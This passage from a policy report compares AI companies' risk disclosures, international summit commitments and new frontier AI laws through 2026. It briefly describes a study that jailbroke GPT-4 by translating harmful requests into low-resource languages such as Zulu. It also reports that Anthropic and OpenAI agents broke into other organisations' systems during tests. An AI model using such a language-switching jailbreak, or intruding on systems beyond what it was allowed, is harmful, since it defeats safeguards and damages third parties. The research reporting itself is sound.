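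Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes that the company expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic has warned that the same process could make a loss of control more likely, and it tells investors that its models' abilities may grow faster than its safety measures. Either the company thinks it can manage the danger, or it thinks a competitor would take the risk anyway. It has given both reasons publicly, but neither is consistent with making it an absolute priority to avoid this risk.

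Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes the filing for treating AI's harms, including job losses, rogue agents and concentrated industry power, only as threats to Anthropic's business. The filing mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills that can follow. Chakravorti wants a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harm the company's products could do to everyone else.

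Any prospectus would have this fault, because its purpose is to inform buyers of shares. Chakravorti has a better argument, based on Anthropic's legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' interests with the public's and report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti says that these reports have so far described effort more than results.

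Some of the proposed contents of the statement don't fit Anthropic well. Chakravorti, who helped assemble a register of 103 AI risks with Oxfam, cites people wrongly flagged by a Dutch fraud algorithm and a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic text. Anthropic didn't make the Dutch system, and the Kenyan case involved OpenAI's ChatGPT. A useful statement would need to cover harms from Claude.

One of the financial risks Anthropic describes in the prospectus also concerns the public. Nolan quotes the company's warning that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry. If it did, victims or taxpayers would have to bear any losses the company couldn't cover itself.

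### What other companies disclose

Most companies say much less about AI's risks. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 American companies for 2020 to 2024. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% to 43%. By 2024, more companies listed AI as a risk than described it as part of their business.

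The researchers then read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies. The sample was 20 companies chosen at random, the 10 largest listed technology companies, and 20 that had just started to mention AI risk without describing AI as part of their business. On average, a company's report had 11 sentences on legal risks and 8 on competition, compared with 5 on harm to society. The researchers found nothing on people losing work to AI or on dangerous capabilities. The large technology companies tended to blame third parties for possible misuse and rarely discussed their own part in it.

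The researchers may have found nothing on lost work partly because of how they sorted the sentences. For years, Microsoft has warned in its annual reports that its reputation could suffer if its AI products became controversial because of their effects on employment, among other things. A reader could count that as a warning about jobs or about reputation, though the harm Microsoft describes is to the company itself.

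British reports show a similar rise. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify passages in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 listed companies. In 2020, 2.8% of the reports mentioned a risk from AI. By 2025 the share was 41.2%, but only 4.3% of that year's reports gave substantive detail, such as a specific mechanism and a concrete safeguard. The share mentioning effects on the workforce rose from 0.3% to 8.5%, though that figure is rough because the model and the human reviewer often disagreed about which kind of risk a passage described. Only seven of the 9,821 reports described harm that AI had already done.

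In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked beyond annual reports. They selected the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 at random from the next 900, then gathered 539 documents, including policies and statements of principle, from the companies' websites and other public sources. A language model coded the passages against a list of 24 AI risks, and people checked the results. The team also invited the companies to correct the record, but only 16 replied.

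Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The table shows how many of the top 100 acknowledged the risks closest to unequal benefits and existential catastrophe, with the two most commonly acknowledged risks for comparison.

| Risk | Companies in the top 100 |
| --- | --- |
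| Discrimination | 41 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4 |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3 |
| Misalignment | 2 |
| Power centralization | 0 |

Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination as a risk and two acknowledged misalignment. The most likely explanation is that companies can already be sued over a biased lending decision, but not yet over a future loss of control. Saeri and colleagues compared the results with the judgements of 272 experts and found no sign that companies were more likely to acknowledge the risks those experts thought most severe.

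None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged power centralization in their documents, though its definition includes an unequal distribution of AI's benefits. Microsoft is certainly one of those companies, so the documents in which it formally discusses AI's risks didn't acknowledge the danger that Nadella has made his main theme. However, the researchers collected most documents in January and February 2026, before his June essay, and they weren't looking for chief executives' speeches.

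The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't listed on a stock exchange. A company can also acknowledge a risk without reducing it. Seventy-one of the top 100 reported some precaution, but they rarely said which risk it was meant to address.

### Three companies compared

The evidence is most complete for Anthropic, partly because it has published a prospectus and someone leaked its bill. The table applies the four tests to Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

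| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding rules: catastrophe | Four thresholds; promises to delay only with a clear lead; chose a six-week training delay | Three categories; paused some training and held back its largest run in 2026 | A 2025 framework covers weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy; any resulting delay is unknown |
| Binding rules: jobs and unequal gains | None | None | None in its framework |
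| Research | Publishes on alignment and on AI's economic effects; division of staff and computing power unknown | Publishes on both; division unknown | Publishes on both, including AI use by country; division unknown |
| Money | Founders pledge 80% of their equity, with causes left open; total safety spending unknown | Foundation promises $25 billion for health and safety, with the division unknown; total safety spending unknown | $4 billion for training and education; promises to protect residents' power bills; total safety spending unknown |
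| Politics | $20 million for candidates who favour safeguards; draft bill weaker than Amodei's speeches | President funds a group that opposes state AI rules; any company spending on the 2026 elections is unknown | Spending on the 2026 elections unknown |
| Disclosure to investors | Mentions extinction and concentrated wealth, mostly as risks to the business | Unknown | Mentions employment as a risk to its reputation; did not acknowledge power centralization in the documents Saeri and colleagues studied |

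## How governments have taken up the two concerns

Governments have taken up both concerns since 2023. The focus of their declarations at international summits has shifted from severe harm towards wider access to AI, but their binding laws for frontier developers deal almost entirely with severe harm.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain called the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to build a shared understanding of the risks from the most capable models. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. The declaration doesn't use the words "existential" or "extinction", though the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Bletchley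 as a conversation about existential risks. Governments also addressed access from this first summit, welcoming policies to help poorer countries close the "development gap".

Before the summit, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, published their safety policies in response to a British government paper, according to a UK Parliament record. At the summit, nine companies and 11 governments supported testing models before and after release. The chair's summary, from the UK government (2023), calls this an agreement to "state-led testing". The fuller statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), does not require companies to hand over their models. By late April 2024, three of the four large developers that had agreed to give early access to their models had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary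 safety commitments* (2024).

The official themes of the Seoul summit in May 2024 were safety, innovation and inclusivity. Its best-known result concerned safety. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for severe risks, and 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for such risks.

The Paris summit in February 2025 put less emphasis on safety than earlier summits had. Its statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists AI accessibility as its first priority and also covers market concentration, jobs and energy. The 58 countries and two international bodies that signed it praised the earlier summits' work on safety but added little to it. The United States and Britain did not sign. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity", as quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy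 Landscape* (2025). Within days, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

The companies' new promises in Paris were mostly about money and tools. Google and Salesforce joined Current AI, a partnership for public-interest AI that started with $400 million, according to Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025). OpenAI and the gaming company Roblox backed a foundation that gives away online safety software, according to AFP's *Tech players announce launch of safety tools for AI* (2025). The software helps websites find harmful content, such as child abuse material, but would not stop a model from escaping its developer's control.

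The New Delhi summit went further in February 2026. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) begins from the belief that AI's promise is best realised when "its benefits are shared by humanity". Eighty-seven countries, this time including the United States and Britain, endorsed it, as did the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund. The declaration does not contain the word "risk". Governments at Bletchley had called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of "potential risks", whereas in New Delhi they said that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remained "important".

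The New Delhi Declaration begins with shared benefits, but most of it is about spreading AI and widening access to it. The governments wanted affordable computing, better connectivity, training and wide adoption. They didn't discuss taxes or the ownership of AI, and they dropped the concern about market concentration that many of them had endorsed in Paris. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, notes that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, which the declaration leaves out.

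### The Seoul and New Delhi commitments

The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) lists seven international companies that signed commitments in New Delhi: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four Indian developers also signed there. All seven international companies had previously signed commitments in Seoul. Both sets of commitments are voluntary, but the companies promised very different things in each.

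| | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main concern | Severe harm from frontier models | Uneven use, and models that work poorly outside English |
| Promise | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and publish a framework | Publish anonymised data on how people use AI; improve tests across languages and cultures |
| Deadline | The Paris summit, February 2025 | Usage data by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027 |
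| Effect on a dangerous model | The company must not develop or deploy it if precautions can't keep the risk below the threshold | None |

The Seoul promise was more demanding, and several companies did not keep it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies with published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The list includes only ten of the 16 original signatories. The missing six are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai. Eight of the 12 frameworks included conditions for halting development.

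AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also allows the companies' approaches to "evolve" if they explain the changes publicly. When Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause, in February 2026, it explained why. It is debatable whether its new, conditional promise still satisfies the Seoul commitment not to develop a model whose risks exceed the threshold, and no outside body is responsible for deciding.

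The New Delhi commitments require much less of companies. Anthropic and Microsoft were already publishing figures on AI use, and a company that sells AI in India has commercial reasons to test it in Indian languages. The data could still be valuable. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said it would support policy on "jobs, skills, and economic transformation", according to Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026). But usage data can show that accountants in Mumbai use a model every day without showing whether their pay rose or their employer hired fewer of them. Governments would need to link usage data to wages, prices and profits to find that out.

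Testing in more languages can also help prevent misuse. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. By trying several of these languages for each request, they got usable answers from GPT-4 to 79% of the requests. A company that tests only whether its model is helpful in Zulu would miss this weakness, so the commitment's value for safety depends on what the companies choose to test.

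Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people at the summit had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control with more urgency than ever, but that these risks "didn't make it to the official outcome". The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more hopeful and thought the commitments might start a process that leads to binding agreements.

### The United States in 2026

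The American government treated frontier models as dangerous in June, though its president called the fear of them a hoax three months later. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" that would give officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

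In October, the legal publication Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice. That seems fair, since a company that has watched a competitor lose its best products for 19 days will probably feel it has to comply with the next request. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't easily tell which dangers officials look for or how they decide.

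On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In a post that day, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). The day before, he had told reporters that he would not downplay concerns about the technology. Vance said the administration was concerned too, but he found it odd that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them" and compared it to a Trojan horse. He was making the regulatory capture accusation as a member of the government that could write the rules.

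On 29 September AI executives agreed at the White House to sign a statement of safety principles. The same day, Trump made "super intelligence" the executive branch's preferred term for AI, Stan reports. On 4 October he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. The administration said little about the task force's powers, though putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests a focus on national security.

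In early November, Reuters reported that Trump had said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". These remarks are more cautious than "hoax", but Trump could accept a few tests arranged privately with companies and still oppose a law like New York's.

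The administration supports diffusion based on American technology. At New Delhi, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, urged countries to use it to build their own AI and rejected centralised global oversight. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes this as exporting American chips, cloud services and models. These exports would spread the use of AI, but much of the revenue would go to companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, also raised the problem of control at the summit, arguing that every government and hospital needs access to the "turn-on and turn-off button". The June withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed that Washington was willing to cut off access.

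### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain returned to the subject of control on 30 November 2026, when its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

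The first three of these address loss of control and misuse. Beneficial use could include wider access, but Burnham has not defined it in a way that would oblige anyone to share AI's gains. The compact is still a proposal. Any version that includes the United States must satisfy a president who opposes robust regulation, so it will probably lean towards voluntary principles.

Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Business Quarter reported in December that he wants international principles before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September. If he waits for the G20 talks and they take a year and produce nothing binding, Britain will have neither an international compact nor a law.

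### What the new laws require

The main laws written for frontier developers regulate severe harm. They differ mostly in how much they require companies to show to outsiders.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties or powers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks; reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
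| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in a state law |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Assessment and reduction of large-scale risks; the European Commission can evaluate models, restrict them and impose fines |

California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lost wages. The European rules use a broader idea, *systemic risk*, which covers large-scale effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. An official might stretch that to include mass unemployment, but job loss is not one of the four risks that companies must assess in every case if they follow the code of practice to comply: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

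The laws differ much more in their penalties than in the subjects they cover. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. The European Commission can fine one up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the European maximum is $600 million, or 600 times New York's. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Some lawyers argue that the European law doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research.

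### Laws on jobs, income and access

There appears to be no national tax or public fund designed to share AI's gains with citizens. Governments have done more about access to computing power and about how employers use AI on their staff. The table separates examples of existing measures from proposals.

| Area | Exists | Only proposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax | Ordinary taxes on profits, wages and capital gains, which apply to AI companies too | Taxes on automated labour or on AI use; higher taxes on AI fortunes |
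| Public funds | An American government stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel, acquired in 2025, which pays citizens nothing directly | OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund; a $3 billion Global Fund on AI, sought by the UN secretary-general, António Guterres |
| Worker protection | An EU directive of 2024 that requires a human decision before a gig-work platform dismisses someone; an Illinois law against discriminatory AI in employment, in force since January 2026 | An American bill, introduced in 2025, to make employers report lay-offs caused by AI |
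| Public computing | India's subsidised computing for researchers and start-ups; European supercomputers with access for small firms | CalCompute, a public cluster for California |

The worker protections mostly deal with unfair decisions by software. They would help a courier wrongly suspended by an algorithm, but not the bookkeepers in the earlier example, whose employers no longer need them. New York took a small step towards measuring such job losses in 2025, when it began asking employers, on its official form for large lay-offs, whether automation was a cause.

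Even California's SB 53 has a small part about access, which covers a computing cluster called CalCompute. The legislature ordered a plan for the cluster but must fund it separately. India has gone further in providing computing hardware. At the New Delhi summit, its government said it would buy 20,000 more high-end chips, which The Asia Group reports would double the country's public AI computing capacity within six months.

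The lack of new laws on distribution is weaker evidence of neglect than the table may suggest. Tax systems, unemployment insurance and labour law already existed when ChatGPT appeared, and legislators can raise a tax rate without mentioning AI. No comparable body of law dealt with a model that escapes its developer's control, so governments had more reason to write new laws for that risk. The existing systems could still fail if AI moved income from wages to capital quickly, because many governments rely heavily on taxing wages.

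### Whether the companies' framing caused the changes

The strongest evidence of company influence is that the idea of a capability threshold can be traced from company documents into law. METR, a non-profit group, says that it introduced the idea in 2023 and that a company first tried it that September. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to set thresholds. The European code of 2025 calls for "systemic risk tiers" defined by what models can do, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess "thresholds" for catastrophic risk.

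This is good evidence that companies helped to shape the remedy. Under SB 53, the developer still chooses the thresholds, which suits companies that had already written some. But the evidence doesn't show that companies made governments worry about catastrophe. An outside group devised the method, and the British government encouraged companies to publish their policies before any law required it.

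Campaigners also influenced legislators directly. Bareis and colleagues note that the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, helped draft California's SB 1047. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, so it was not the industry's framing turned into law.

Executives have more directly shaped the White House's recent language. If the unnamed sources are right, Zuckerberg wrote a draft of the principles agreed at the September lunch. According to the reports Stan collects, Huang pushed for the name "super intelligence". This is weaker evidence of influence, because the reports don't establish whether he suggested the name to Trump or promoted it after Trump had chosen it.

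Politicians sometimes cite the companies openly. In an interview quoted by ABC News, the leader of the House Democrats, Hakeem Jeffries, said on 13 September that Congress should act so that "we can slow down, as the CEOs have recently acknowledged". Amodei's call gave Jeffries an argument, but it may not have changed his mind, and his party did not control the House. Trump and Vance heard the same warnings and responded with ridicule and suspicion.

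The summits are the best evidence that companies don't set the agenda. Seven companies signed promises in both Seoul and New Delhi, but the two sets of promises were very different, and the difference follows the hosts' priorities. Anthropic signed commitments in New Delhi that had nothing to do with catastrophe, only weeks after Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*. The companies may still have influenced how demanding the promises were, because a host that wants famous executives to attend has a reason to ask for something they will readily sign.

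Companies gave different reasons even when they signed the same text. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Anthropic stressed safety testing, Meta praised open models and wide access, and Cohere welcomed attention to disinformation and bias. Governments could choose whichever of these reasons suited them.

Four other explanations compete with company framing, and each fits part of the record.

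| Explanation | What it fits | What it doesn't explain | Evidence that would help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elections | The American shift between Seoul and Paris, after Trump replaced Biden | Why India put access first | Party documents and draft policies from before each change of government |
| Competition with China | Trump's condition on guardrails; the focus on industry in Paris | Why he accepted guardrails at all | Records of the options officials considered and why they rejected some |
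| Incidents | The planned European investigations | The American actions of June, which came before the attack on Hugging Face | Official decisions that cite a particular incident |
| Public opinion | Trump's milder tone around the November elections | Why so few voters had put AI among their top issues by June | Dated internal polling, compared with changes in politicians' positions |

Observers mostly explained the Paris summit by factors other than how companies framed the risks. The political scientist Rob Reich told Stanford HAI that it reflected a combination of French ambition, the movement for open-source AI, and the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model had appeared weeks earlier. Scott (2025), in *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety*, pointed to new leaders in Washington and Brussels and to competition between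 economies. These explanations don't rule out company influence, since companies were involved in the open-source movement.

In several cases, timing is the only evidence that companies influenced governments. Nadella said at Davos that "diffusion is everything" a month before governments in New Delhi took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. But economists had used the word for decades, and India had been subsidising access to computing since 2024. On 30 November, Altman and Burnham both insisted on human control, but the shared date and idea don't show that one influenced the other. Trump's language softened in November after the White House lunch, but the change also followed months of break-ins and coincided with the midterm elections.

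To test these cases, researchers would need dated drafts of the official texts that show who proposed each change. If a distinctive phrase appeared first in a company's submission, then in a draft and finally in the law, that would be strong evidence of the company's influence, especially if officials kept the phrase when other companies objected. Minutes of meetings would help show whether officials had already decided on a policy and used the companies' words to defend it.
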